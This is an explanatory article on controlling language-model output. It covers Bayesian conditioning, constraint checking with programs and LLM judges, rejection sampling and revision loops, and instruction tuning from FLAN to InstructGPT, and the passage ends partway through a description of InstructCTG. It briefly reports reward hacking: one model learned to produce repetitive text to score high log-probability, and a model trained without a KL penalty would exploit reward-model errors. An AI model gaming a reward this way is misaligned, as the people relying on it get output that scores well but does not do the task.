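# Controlling what language models write through instructions and control codes

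## What it means to condition a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and writes by choosing text according to those probabilities. Conditioning the model means making the probabilities depend on something extra, such as a written instruction, a label, or a signal that a program applies while the model writes. Researchers call this controllable text generation. A shop might use it to keep product descriptions under sixty words, or a software company might use it to get every reply in a format that its code can read.

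In their survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) require that controlled text meet the stated condition and that it stay fluent, helpful and varied. Their example of text that meets the condition but isn't fluent is a reply to someone who wants advice on growing tomatoes: "Tomatoes need sun water good grow." Much of the difficulty in the field comes from the tension between these two requirements, and the mathematics of conditioning has a separate term for each.

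### Tokens and next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 entries. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones tend to be split into several. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, gives "trumpet" as one token and "flugelhorn" as four (fl, ug, el, horn). OpenAI's rule of thumb for English text is that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens are about 75 words. This matters when someone asks for an exact length, because the tokens a model generates do not line up with the words or letters the person is counting.

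A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding procedure picks one, appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) point out in *CTRL* that after the question "What is the capital of Australia?" a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and other cities. A procedure that draws at random from these probabilities will therefore sometimes name the wrong city.

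The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. Write y for the text and y₁, y₂ and so on for its tokens, and read the vertical bar as "given":

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × … × p(end | y)

The last factor is the probability of a special token that marks the end of the text. If a model gives the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and gives the end token 0.5, the reply has probability 0.09. This factorisation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence, and training provides good estimates of the factors.

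A product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer, so researchers compare texts by an average over tokens. The usual measure is perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. A model that gives every token of a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text, as if it were choosing evenly among four options at each step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use perplexity to measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values being better. Low perplexity is a poor measure of writing quality, though. When Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, rewarded a model directly for a high average log-probability, it learned to produce highly predictable output such as repeated phrases.

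### Adding a condition

Now let c stand for a condition. It joins the material to the right of the bar in every factor:

p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | y₁, c) × … × p(end | y, c)

A conditioned language model predicts every token, from first to last, given the condition c. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on texts that each began with a label, so it learns the distribution of text given c, where c is the label. In everyday use, c is whatever a person types.

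The formula does not guarantee that the text will follow c. Whether it does depends on which continuations the model learned to assign high probability, so it matters a great deal whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned model. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, such as web pages, textbooks and code. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on instructions paired with good responses.

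A base model given an instruction may continue with similar text instead of following it. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gives the example of asking the base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might respond with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Leike explains that the model guesses at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random web page. On a web page, "Explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old" could well belong to a list of exercises, and the most likely text after one exercise is another. The request does condition the output in the full mathematical sense, but it does not work as an order. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the same cause, which is that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text rather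 than to perform the task a user wants.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that better training text does not remove the problem. A good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer on purpose and then explains the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may complete "Answer:" with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. This is not an error if the model is judged only on whether its continuation is plausible.

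A prompt can be written so that the text one wants is a base model's most likely continuation. One way is to write the opening of the desired document. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) in effect recommends this, replacing "Write me a 1000 word essay on..." with "This is a 1000 word essay on...". Another way is to show examples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) notes that base models do not reliably follow an instruction given without examples, so its experiments put three question-and-answer pairs before the real question. Instruction tuning achieves the same result by changing the model instead of the prompt.

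### Where control can enter

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

With those in hand, there are five places where someone can apply control:

- A user or developer can state the requirement in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts to write.
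- A developer can build it into the training data, by labelling texts with control codes or by pairing instructions with responses that carry them out.
- A developer can make it part of the training reward, so that responses which meet the requirement score higher.
- A program can change the token probabilities during decoding, for instance by striking out every token that would break a rule.
- A researcher can add a steering vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way from its input to the next-token probabilities.

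Developers finish changing the training data or the reward before anyone makes a request. The other forms of control act while the model is running, and they require different levels of access. Someone with only a chat window can control the model only through the prompt. Changing token probabilities requires access to the decoding step, and steering requires access to the model's internals.

### The request and the constraint

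Most real instructions combine a task description with a set of constraints on how to do the task. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) defines an instruction this way, and counts a response as following the instruction only if it meets every constraint. Let x be the task description, or request, c the constraints and y the response. The quantity of interest is p(y | x, c), the probability of the response given the request and the constraints.

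Bayes' rule splits it in two. The probability that the response is y and that the constraint holds can be written in either order:

p(y | x) × p(c | y, x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Divide both sides by p(c | x):

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it plays no part in ranking them, and what remains is

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

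where ∝ means "is proportional to". Yoon and colleagues start from this identity. The factor p(c | y, x) favours responses that meet the constraint. The factor p(y | x), which statisticians call the prior, favours responses that the model would naturally give to the request if there were no constraint. These are close to the two demands in the survey by Liang and colleagues.

An example shows how the factors trade off. Suppose someone asks for a cheerful description of a wet Sunday, and only two responses are possible, one gloomy and one sunny. The model would normally write the gloomy one, which has a prior probability of 0.9, but a reader would accept it as cheerful with probability 0.1. The sunny one has a prior probability of 0.1, and a reader would accept it as cheerful with probability 0.9.

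| Response | Prior p(y given x) | Meets constraint p(c given y, x) | Product | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Sunny | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The products add up to 0.18, which is p(c | x), the probability that a response written without regard to the constraint would meet it. Dividing each product by 0.18 gives 0.5. The constraint raises the probability of the sunny response from 0.1 to only 0.5 because the prior favors the other response.

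Both factors are needed. The model writes as if the constraint were not there when only the prior is used. If only the constraint is used, every text that meets it counts as equally good, including texts that ignore the request. The reply "Hooray!", for example, is cheerful but says nothing about Sunday. The prior is also an imperfect guide to quality, since it measures how likely a particular model is to write a text, and a base model may be likely to respond to a request with a list of further exercises. The identity therefore preserves the quality of an answer only to the extent that the model already answers the plain request well.

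### Hard and soft constraints

A response plainly meets or fails a hard constraint, so p(c | y, x) is either 1 or 0. A soft constraint is a matter of degree or judgement, so p(c | y, x) can lie anywhere between. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by how they are checked. Simple rules or code can check a hard constraint such as length, while checking a soft one such as style requires a judgement about meaning. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) lists a JSON format (a standard layout for data), three bullet points and exactly 100 words as hard constraints, and an emotional tone as a soft one. Liang and colleagues instead use "hard" for control over content and "soft" for control over attributes such as sentiment, which only partly overlaps with the distinction in *VerIF*.

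Conditioning a language model on a hard constraint means removing every text that breaks the rule and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the most likely one contains a forbidden word. The other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and the ratio between them stays at three to two. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, treat preserving these relative probabilities as the mark of true conditioning. A method that returned any permitted text, regardless of its probability, would satisfy the rule but could produce much worse writing.

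### Why exact conditioning is out of reach

The calculation is easy with two or three candidate responses, but a real model can produce vastly more. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of twenty tokens, and p(c | x) is a sum over all possible texts of any length. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) describes both computing this sum and sampling exactly from the conditioned distribution as generally intractable.

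Generating text one token at a time does not avoid this difficulty. To condition the next token properly, one has to know how likely each candidate is to lead to a finished text that meets the constraint. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that this requires a sum over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Lipkin and colleagues give an example of a model failing because it does not look ahead. No word may exceed five characters, and the model has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every word so far follows the rule, but the obvious ending, "mortgage", would break it, and the model has no good alternative.

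The most direct remedy is to let the model write freely and discard drafts until one meets the constraint. This method, called rejection sampling, is exact, but it needs 1 / p(c | x) drafts on average. That is between five and six drafts in the wet Sunday example, and a million for a constraint that one draft in a million meets by chance.

An alternative that takes less computation is to put the constraint in the prompt and use the model's own estimate of p(y | x, c). This requires no sum, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be right. Xefteri and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, for a sentence with the grammatical pattern "There is [adverb] a [noun]". It wrote "There is clearly a big problem", which includes an adjective the pattern doesn't allow. The sentence is natural English, so the error was in applying the constraint rather than in the prior.

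Training can also approximate the conditioned distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, begin with a problem in plain reinforcement learning: a model that maximises a reward r(y) and nothing else ends up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Developers usually counter this with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the original. Korbak and colleagues show that with the penalty in place the ideal result of training is

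p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same shape as the Bayes identity, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward where p(c | y, x) stood. Choose the reward so that exp(r/β) equals 0.1 for the gloomy description and 0.9 for the sunny one, and ideal training ends at 0.5 each. Without the penalty it ends with the sunny text every time.

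Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extend the Bayesian interpretation to prompts and activations. They propose that the examples in a prompt add evidence for a kind of behaviour, while a steering vector shifts the prior, and that the two effects add on a logarithmic scale. They tested this on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so it is unclear how well it holds for the largest models.

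Korbak and colleagues therefore separate the task of defining the target distribution from the task of getting a model to sample from it. Either can fail without the other. If the descriptions of Sunday keep coming out gloomy, the scorer may be rating gloomy text as cheerful, in which case a more powerful method will only produce more gloomy text. Or the scorer may be accurate, but the method may never get the model close to the distribution that the scorer defines.

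## Turning a requirement into an instruction and a test

People who need text from a model usually start with a vague request. Suppose an internet provider has maintenance planned for Tuesday night, and a manager asks a model for a short, reassuring notice to customers that mentions the maintenance and the refund and ends in an engaging way. If the manager dislikes the result, nobody can say which part of the instruction it failed, because "short", "reassuring" and "engaging" are too vague. The manager has to separate the constraints from the request, then word each one so that two people reading the same draft would agree on whether it passes.

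### The kinds of constraint

Most constraints concern a text's length, syntax, topic, sentiment, style or format, or the words it must include or avoid. Chen, Xu and colleagues divide some of these further in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions*. A length can be exact, a minimum, a maximum, a range or an approximate figure. A keyword constraint can require a word, exclude it, or ask for one of two. "About 90 words" and "80 to 100 words" may express the same wish, but only the range specifies which lengths fail.

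Constraints on words, length and format are usually hard, while those on topic, sentiment and style are usually soft. Syntax falls in between, because a program can easily check whether a text ends with a question mark but needs a grammatical analysis to check whether a sentence contains a subordinate clause.

### The customer notice

After some discussion the manager settles on 80 to 100 words, two required terms, a calm tone and a closing question. The new instruction reads:

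> Write a notice to our broadband customers. Their service will be off from 1 a.m. to 4 a.m. on Tuesday while engineers work on the lines. Routers will reconnect by themselves. Phones and alarms that run over broadband will not work during that time. Each customer gets £2 off the next bill. Use 80 to 100 words. Include the exact phrases "planned maintenance" and "service credit". Keep the tone calm by stating plainly what will happen and what the customer should do. End with a question asking whether the customer needs help to prepare. Write only the notice.

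| Constraint | Vague wording | Better wording | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "short" | "Use 80 to 100 words" | A program splits the text at spaces and counts the pieces |
| Required terms | "mention the maintenance and the refund" | "Include the exact phrases…" | A program searches for both phrases, ignoring capitals |
| Tone | "reassuring" | "Keep the tone calm: state plainly…" | An LLM judge answers whether the notice avoids alarm, blame and pressure; a person checks a sample |
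| Closing question | "end in an engaging way" | "End with a question asking whether…" | A program looks for a final question mark; an LLM judge checks what the question asks |

This draft passes:

> Your broadband will be off from 1 a.m. to 4 a.m. on Tuesday while our engineers do planned maintenance on the lines in your area. You do not need to switch anything off, and your router will reconnect by itself when the work ends. Phones and alarms that run over broadband will not work during that time, so please keep a charged mobile nearby. We will credit £2 to your next bill. Do you need help to prepare?

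Even a word count depends on a counting rule. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, count the pieces between spaces in the model's whole output, including headings and any remarks around the answer. By that rule the notice has 84 words. Writing "1am" and "4am" without spaces would reduce it to 82, and the same change would make an 80-word notice fail. An opening line such as "Here is the notice you asked for:" would add seven words, and an offer of changes at the end would make the output fail the closing-question test. The instruction ends with "Write only the notice" to prevent such additions.

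A requirement about tone needs different preparation. The manager can give two colleagues the same ten drafts and ask each which ones are calm. If they often disagree, the constraint needs better wording before anyone concludes that the model failed to follow it.

### Choosing the checker

Programs should check any requirement that can be tested by counting or matching, because language models check these badly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 820 outputs, 429 of which broke their instructions. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, approved 347 of these when it judged each output against the whole instruction at once. It tended to estimate word counts instead of counting the words.

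The checker NSVIF uses an LLM to break the instruction into separate constraints. For a constraint such as length, the LLM writes a short program. For one such as tone, it writes a question for an LLM judge. A logic solver then combines the results. With GPT-4.1, NSVIF approved only 23 bad outputs. A version without the programs, which had the LLM judge each constraint separately, approved 81. Much of the gain therefore came from breaking up the instruction.

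All 23 remaining errors occurred because GPT-4.1 changed the text while passing it to the checking program. The internet provider can avoid this by writing its few tests by hand and running them directly on the draft. Leaving the job to a small model is risky because GPT-4o-mini misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 cases, and might test whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

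LLM judges also differ from one another. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. It used GPT-5.2 as its judge and repeated a sample of the verdicts with Claude Opus 4.7. The two judges agreed on 62.1% of the 116 cases that both decided. For the tone of the notice, a person should therefore label a few dozen drafts and check that the chosen judge agrees with those labels.

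### Examples, and where to put the instruction

The instruction above is zero-shot, meaning it includes no finished examples. A few-shot prompt includes some, though instruction-tuned models, unlike base models, usually don't need them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that later models may work without carefully built examples while remaining sensitive to phrasing, the requested format and how a conversation is divided into turns.

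Zero-shot prompting is therefore a reasonable start. Examples are most useful for tone, since two approved notices may show what the company means by "calm" better than a definition would. But the model may also copy an example's length, layout and ending. If the approved notices run to 130 words, the drafts may too, even if the instruction asks for a different length. Any notice used as an example should pass the same tests as the drafts.

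A developer can also choose what to put in the system prompt and what to put in the user message. Putting the rules for every notice in the system prompt and the facts about Tuesday in the user message keeps them organized, but there is little sign that models follow rules more often when they are in the system prompt. Huang and colleagues gave nine models pairs of contradictory style rules, each rule in a different place, and swapped the places between runs. The models followed rules in system prompts, user messages and project files (documents of standing rules kept with the code) about equally often, and more often than rules in the descriptions of tools or skills. This result pools four pairs of rules, and only six of the nine models showed the full ordering individually.

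### Asking, forbidding and rephrasing

Two instructions can mean the same thing to a reader but produce quite different results. Zhan and colleagues gave models 100 short questions to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and varied only the sentence that set the length. The table gives the share of answers with the right number of words, pooled over eleven models.

| Wording | Correct length |
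|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |

The difference between asking and forbidding does not explain the last two rows. Nor does it explain a further test on nine models, in which "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7% against 54.9% for the plain request, even though it forbids nothing. The wordings that did well all keep the phrase "exactly N words" together, which may matter more than whether the sentence is positive. This is only a guess, because the experiment did not isolate it.

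When a keyword had to appear exactly once, compliance fell from 77.4% with a positive request to 44.3% with an "avoid" wording, mostly because the models left the keyword out altogether. With a range of 8 to 12 words, it fell only from 89.4% to 80.6%, and with a strict JSON format the "avoid" wording did best. A plain positive request is a good first draft of a constraint, but only testing will show whether it works. A current model that reasons before it answers would probably comply more often than these figures suggest, since GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in the study, ran with its reasoning turned off.

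Banning a word can backfire because the instruction has to mention it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies requests like asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris", and finds that the instruction sometimes makes the forbidden word more probable. This isn't the usual outcome. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played Taboo, a game of describing a word without using certain related words. Models that had not seen the list of banned words succeeded in only 25% to 34% of descriptions. With the list, accuracy was 72.2% when reasoning was turned off and higher when it was on. If the provider dislikes the word "outage", the safest course is to supply a replacement ("call the work 'planned maintenance' throughout") and also have a program search the output for "outage".

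Ordinary paraphrase does less harm than these contrasts suggest. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the 541 prompts of IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that code can check, and wrote nine close variants of each. Three variants rephrased the prompt, and the other six added a harmless constraint or changed a detail, such as the number of words. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts. It passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, but all ten versions in only 78.4%.

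Small changes in a number can also affect whether a prompt works. With the small model Qwen3-8B, many prompts that had passed with "at most 600" words failed with "at most 610". A template that works for an 80-to-100-word notice therefore needs retesting when someone changes the range to 120 to 150 words.

### Constraints that go against a model's habits

A model may meet a constraint only because it would have done so without being told. To separate this from real compliance, Huang and colleagues tried tagging each of 642 rules as matching, opposing or neutral to models' default behaviour. For many of the rules, they ran tasks on nine models with the rule left out, and based the tag on the models' behaviour when at least five agreed. The other tags came from earlier labelling, some of it of unknown origin.

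They then tested twelve models on 60 coding tasks. Every model scored lower on the rules that went against habit than it did overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points (5.81 on average). Because those rules made up just over half of the verdicts in the overall score, the gap between them and the other rules is about 12 points. Most verdicts relied on the LLM judge, which agreed poorly with another judge, but the gap was larger among verdicts that came from programs alone. Models broke rules that demanded something about as often (23.8%) as rules that forbade or capped something (20.8%), which is another reason not to treat forbidding as the main problem.

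Guessing at a model's habits is unreliable. In *AgentCTG*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) used a system built on the model Qwen-max to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. The system made negative text positive in 90.0% of cases but positive text negative in only 65.1%. They attributed this gap to a habit of positive writing learned from mostly positive training data. Yet when they gave Qwen-max a plain instruction, it was better at making text negative (68.6%) than positive (33.3%).

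The provider can measure the habit by asking the model for twenty notices without mentioning tone or length. The share that meets a constraint anyway estimates p(c | x), the denominator in Bayes' rule. If eighteen notices come out calm, the tone instruction can add little, and a high pass rate for tone is weak evidence that the model follows instructions. If only two are between 80 and 100 words long, the provider should spend most of the testing on length.

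### Sampling with checks

A good instruction still fails some of the time. Suppose drafts of the notice meet the length constraint 70% of the time, include both terms 95%, have the right tone 90% and close with a proper question 67%. If these successes are independent, a draft meets all four requirements with probability 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.4.

The provider can draw several drafts, test each one and send the first that passes. This is rejection sampling with a limit on the number of drafts. If each draft passes with probability p, then n independent drafts include at least one pass with probability

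1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draft has a 0.4 chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four independent drafts passes is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87. With eight drafts, it rises to 0.98. Dong and colleagues found large gains from this method. With three drafts per prompt and a code check, the small model Qwen3-4B was more reliable across the ten variants than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B was with one draft. The gains levelled off at around twelve drafts.

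The formula fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Suppose the model passes 80% of the time on half of the provider's notices and never on the other half. The average is still 0.4, but four drafts now produce a pass for only 50% of notices, because extra drafts don't help with the half it always fails. GPT-5's failures on the prompt variants were also concentrated in certain tasks. If they had been independent, at the rate for the original prompts, it would have passed all ten versions about 66% of the time, but it passed them all 78.4% of the time. Drafts also resemble each other when the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly decoding favours the most likely tokens, is low. At zero, every draft is essentially the same.

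A weak checker is a worse problem, since extra drafts can't fix it. Take the error rates that Su and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 as a plain judge, which approved 99.5% of good outputs and 81% of bad ones. If 40% of drafts are good, the share of approved drafts that are good is

(0.4 × 0.995) / (0.4 × 0.995 + 0.6 × 0.81) = 0.45

This checking raises the share of good drafts among those sent out from 40% to only 45%. With NSVIF's error rates, the share would be 92%. Generating more drafts makes it more likely that one is approved, but it doesn't change the chance that an approved draft is good.

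Four drafts also take about four times the computation of one, plus the checks. This hardly matters for a notice to thousands of customers, but it might for a chat reply that has to appear within a second. Running the programs first and calling the LLM judge only on drafts that pass saves some money. Asking the model beforehand whether it expects to comply doesn't help, because when Dong and colleagues tried this with two small models, the models' stated confidence predicted success little better than chance.

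### Revising a failed draft

The provider can return a failed draft to the model instead of starting again, and should include a specific description of the fault. Su and colleagues let GPT-4.1 revise its responses to nine instructions it had failed to follow. The model fixed all nine in under five rounds when the feedback named the broken constraint, but three were still wrong after fifteen rounds when the feedback was only that the output had failed. Nine cases are few, but the advice is easy to follow. For example, "The notice has 77 words; add between 3 and 23" is more useful than "Try again".

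Revised drafts depend on the ones before them, so the formula for independent draws no longer applies. Revision can work better than fresh draws when a draft is nearly right, but it can also break a requirement the draft already met. For example, a model asked to add ten words to a draft that must end with a question might add a sentence after the question. Every test therefore has to run again after every revision.

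*C3TG*, a system by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), builds this concern into its score. Classifiers, which are small models trained to recognise one attribute each, rate a draft for qualities such as joy, humour or formality. The system then computes

E = Σ αᵢ |Cᵢ(new) − Tᵢ| + Σ βⱼ |Cⱼ(new) − Cⱼ(old)|

where C is a classifier's score for an attribute, T is the target, and α and β are weights. The first sum measures how far the draft is from its targets. The second penalises changes to attributes that the current revision was supposed to leave alone. A language model turns these numbers into a request such as "slightly raise humour and keep the theme of courage", and the cycle repeats until E is low enough or the rounds run out.

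On a set of short stories, accuracy rose from 65.2% without revision to 74.2% after one round, 85.6% after two and 90.4% for the full system. Without the penalty on side effects, accuracy was 78.5%. Ordinary prompting did nearly as well as the full system, reaching 89.5% on the same stories. Human raters gave the two methods almost identical marks for matching the requested attributes (4.74 and 4.73 out of 5), though they found the revised stories more fluent. On longer and more varied stories, revision had a clearer lead in classifier accuracy, 85.6% against 80.0%.

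Zhou and colleagues tested revision on rewriting navigation instructions in a character's voice without losing the directions, a task closer to the customer notice. In their system, one model writes, several others each inspect one aspect of the draft, and the writer revises from their pooled comments. Human reviewers accepted 33% of the full system's outputs unchanged and rejected 30%, while they accepted 12% from a single model that reviewed its own work. With separate inspectors alone, the acceptance rate was only 17%. Most of the remaining gain came after the system also expanded the character description into a fuller prompt before writing, but the final version added voting between drafts too, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

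A revision loop also needs a limit. Su and colleagues point out that an instruction no text can satisfy may keep a system retrying forever. If the provider's lawyers require every notice to end with a phone number, and nobody removes the earlier request to end with a question, every draft will fail. After perhaps five rounds, the program should stop and give a person the best draft and a list of the tests it failed.

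## Training a model to follow written instructions

The instruction for the customer notice works because developers had already trained the model to carry out requests. A base model given the same instruction might have added a few more rules for notices instead of writing one. In 2021, researchers trained models to follow instructions by rewriting existing datasets as instructions. OpenAI went further in 2022 by paying people to write and compare responses. Developers now combine the two approaches, but use other models for most of the writing and comparing.

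### Existing tasks rewritten as instructions

A dataset for a language task usually pairs inputs with correct outputs, such as English sentences with French translations, or film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative". In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 such datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each, such as "Please translate this sentence to French" followed by the sentence. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of labelling one. They then fine-tuned a base model of 137 billion parameters on the templated examples and called the resulting model FLAN.

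"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general. It sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and trained a separate copy of the model for each type tested, leaving that type out of training. With no examples in the prompt, and with the template that had done best on validation data, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It gained little where the task was to finish an incomplete sentence or paragraph, because a base model already continues text and an instruction to do so adds almost nothing. On seven tests of commonsense and pronoun reference, most of them in that form, FLAN beat its own base model on only three.

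Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's gains came from the instructions or just from practice on many tasks. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the task and dataset in front, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". Both did substantially worse than FLAN on unseen types of task. A dataset name works much like a control code, since the model learns what it means by seeing it in training. The name of a new dataset therefore helps the model little, unlike a new instruction, which is made of words it already knows.

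*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) found that instruction tuning helped models of 68 and 137 billion parameters with unseen tasks but harmed those of 8 billion or fewer. It suggested that the small models had used up their capacity on the training tasks. Later work showed that smaller models could also learn to follow instructions. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a model of 11 billion parameters that matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task absent from T0's training. By 2026, models of 4 billion parameters could follow most checkable instructions.

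T0 had a different architecture from FLAN and was trained on more varied prompts. Thirty-six contributors wrote 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, in whatever style they liked. Training on more prompts per dataset raised the median score on unseen tasks and made scores depend less on how a prompt was worded. But the organisers removed prompts that required explicit counting, so T0's training included few requirements such as "exactly 100 words".

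### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward

Academic datasets mostly cover tasks with a short correct answer, because these are easy to score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts from people using OpenAI's models, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. One sample prompt is a request for a story about a bear who makes friends with a seal at the beach, which has no single correct answer. They hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement that such tasks need, and trained GPT-3 in three stages to produce InstructGPT.

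In the demonstration stage, contractors wrote good responses to prompts, including some prompts they had written themselves. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompt-response pairs. The model learned to predict the contractors' text, just as a base model learns to predict web text.

In the comparison stage, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. Ouyang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model, a language model of 6 billion parameters altered to output a single number for a prompt and response. Training minimises

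L = −average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the contractor preferred, y⁻ the other response and r the reward model's score. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which here is the predicted probability that a person prefers y⁺. If the reward model scores the two responses at 2 and 1, the difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores them the wrong way round, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

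In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote its own responses to about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scored them. No person judged these responses. Training maximises

J = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E′[ log π(z) ]

where

- x is a prompt, y is a response to it by the model in training, and E is the average over such pairs;
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score;
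- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the demonstration-trained model gave it at the start;
- β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model;
- z is a text from GPT-3's original training data, E′ is the average over such texts, and γ sets how much they count.

If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was at the start, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 from its score. Averaged over the trained model's responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments, and without the penalty the language model would learn to produce text that scores well because of the reward model's errors. Ouyang and colleagues added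 the γ term because reinforcement learning had lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tasks, including translation and reading comprehension.

When γ is zero, this is the penalised objective that Korbak and colleagues analysed, with the demonstration-trained model as the prior and the contractors' preferences replacing p(c | y, x). But the contractors judged each response as a whole. If a prompt asked for 100 words, they could still prefer a charming reply of 115 words to a dull one of 100, and the reward model would learn to score the longer reply higher. InstructGPT met explicit constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more often than GPT-3, but only because contractors tended to prefer responses that met them.

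Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. When GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

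The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, which favoured InstructGPT, but the models ranked much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences to those who had. However, any two of the training contractors agreed on the better response only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had not learned from with 69.6% accuracy.

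### Working backwards from finished sentences

Paying people to write examples for every kind of constraint would cost a great deal. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, avoided this by starting with the text. Any sentence already meets countless constraints, so a program can find some of them and write the instruction that the sentence would have satisfied. Their system, InstructCTG, builds a training example in five steps:

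1. Take a sentence from C4, a large collection of web text. One of theirs is "The information was forwarded to Simpson's prosecutors, but it was ignored."
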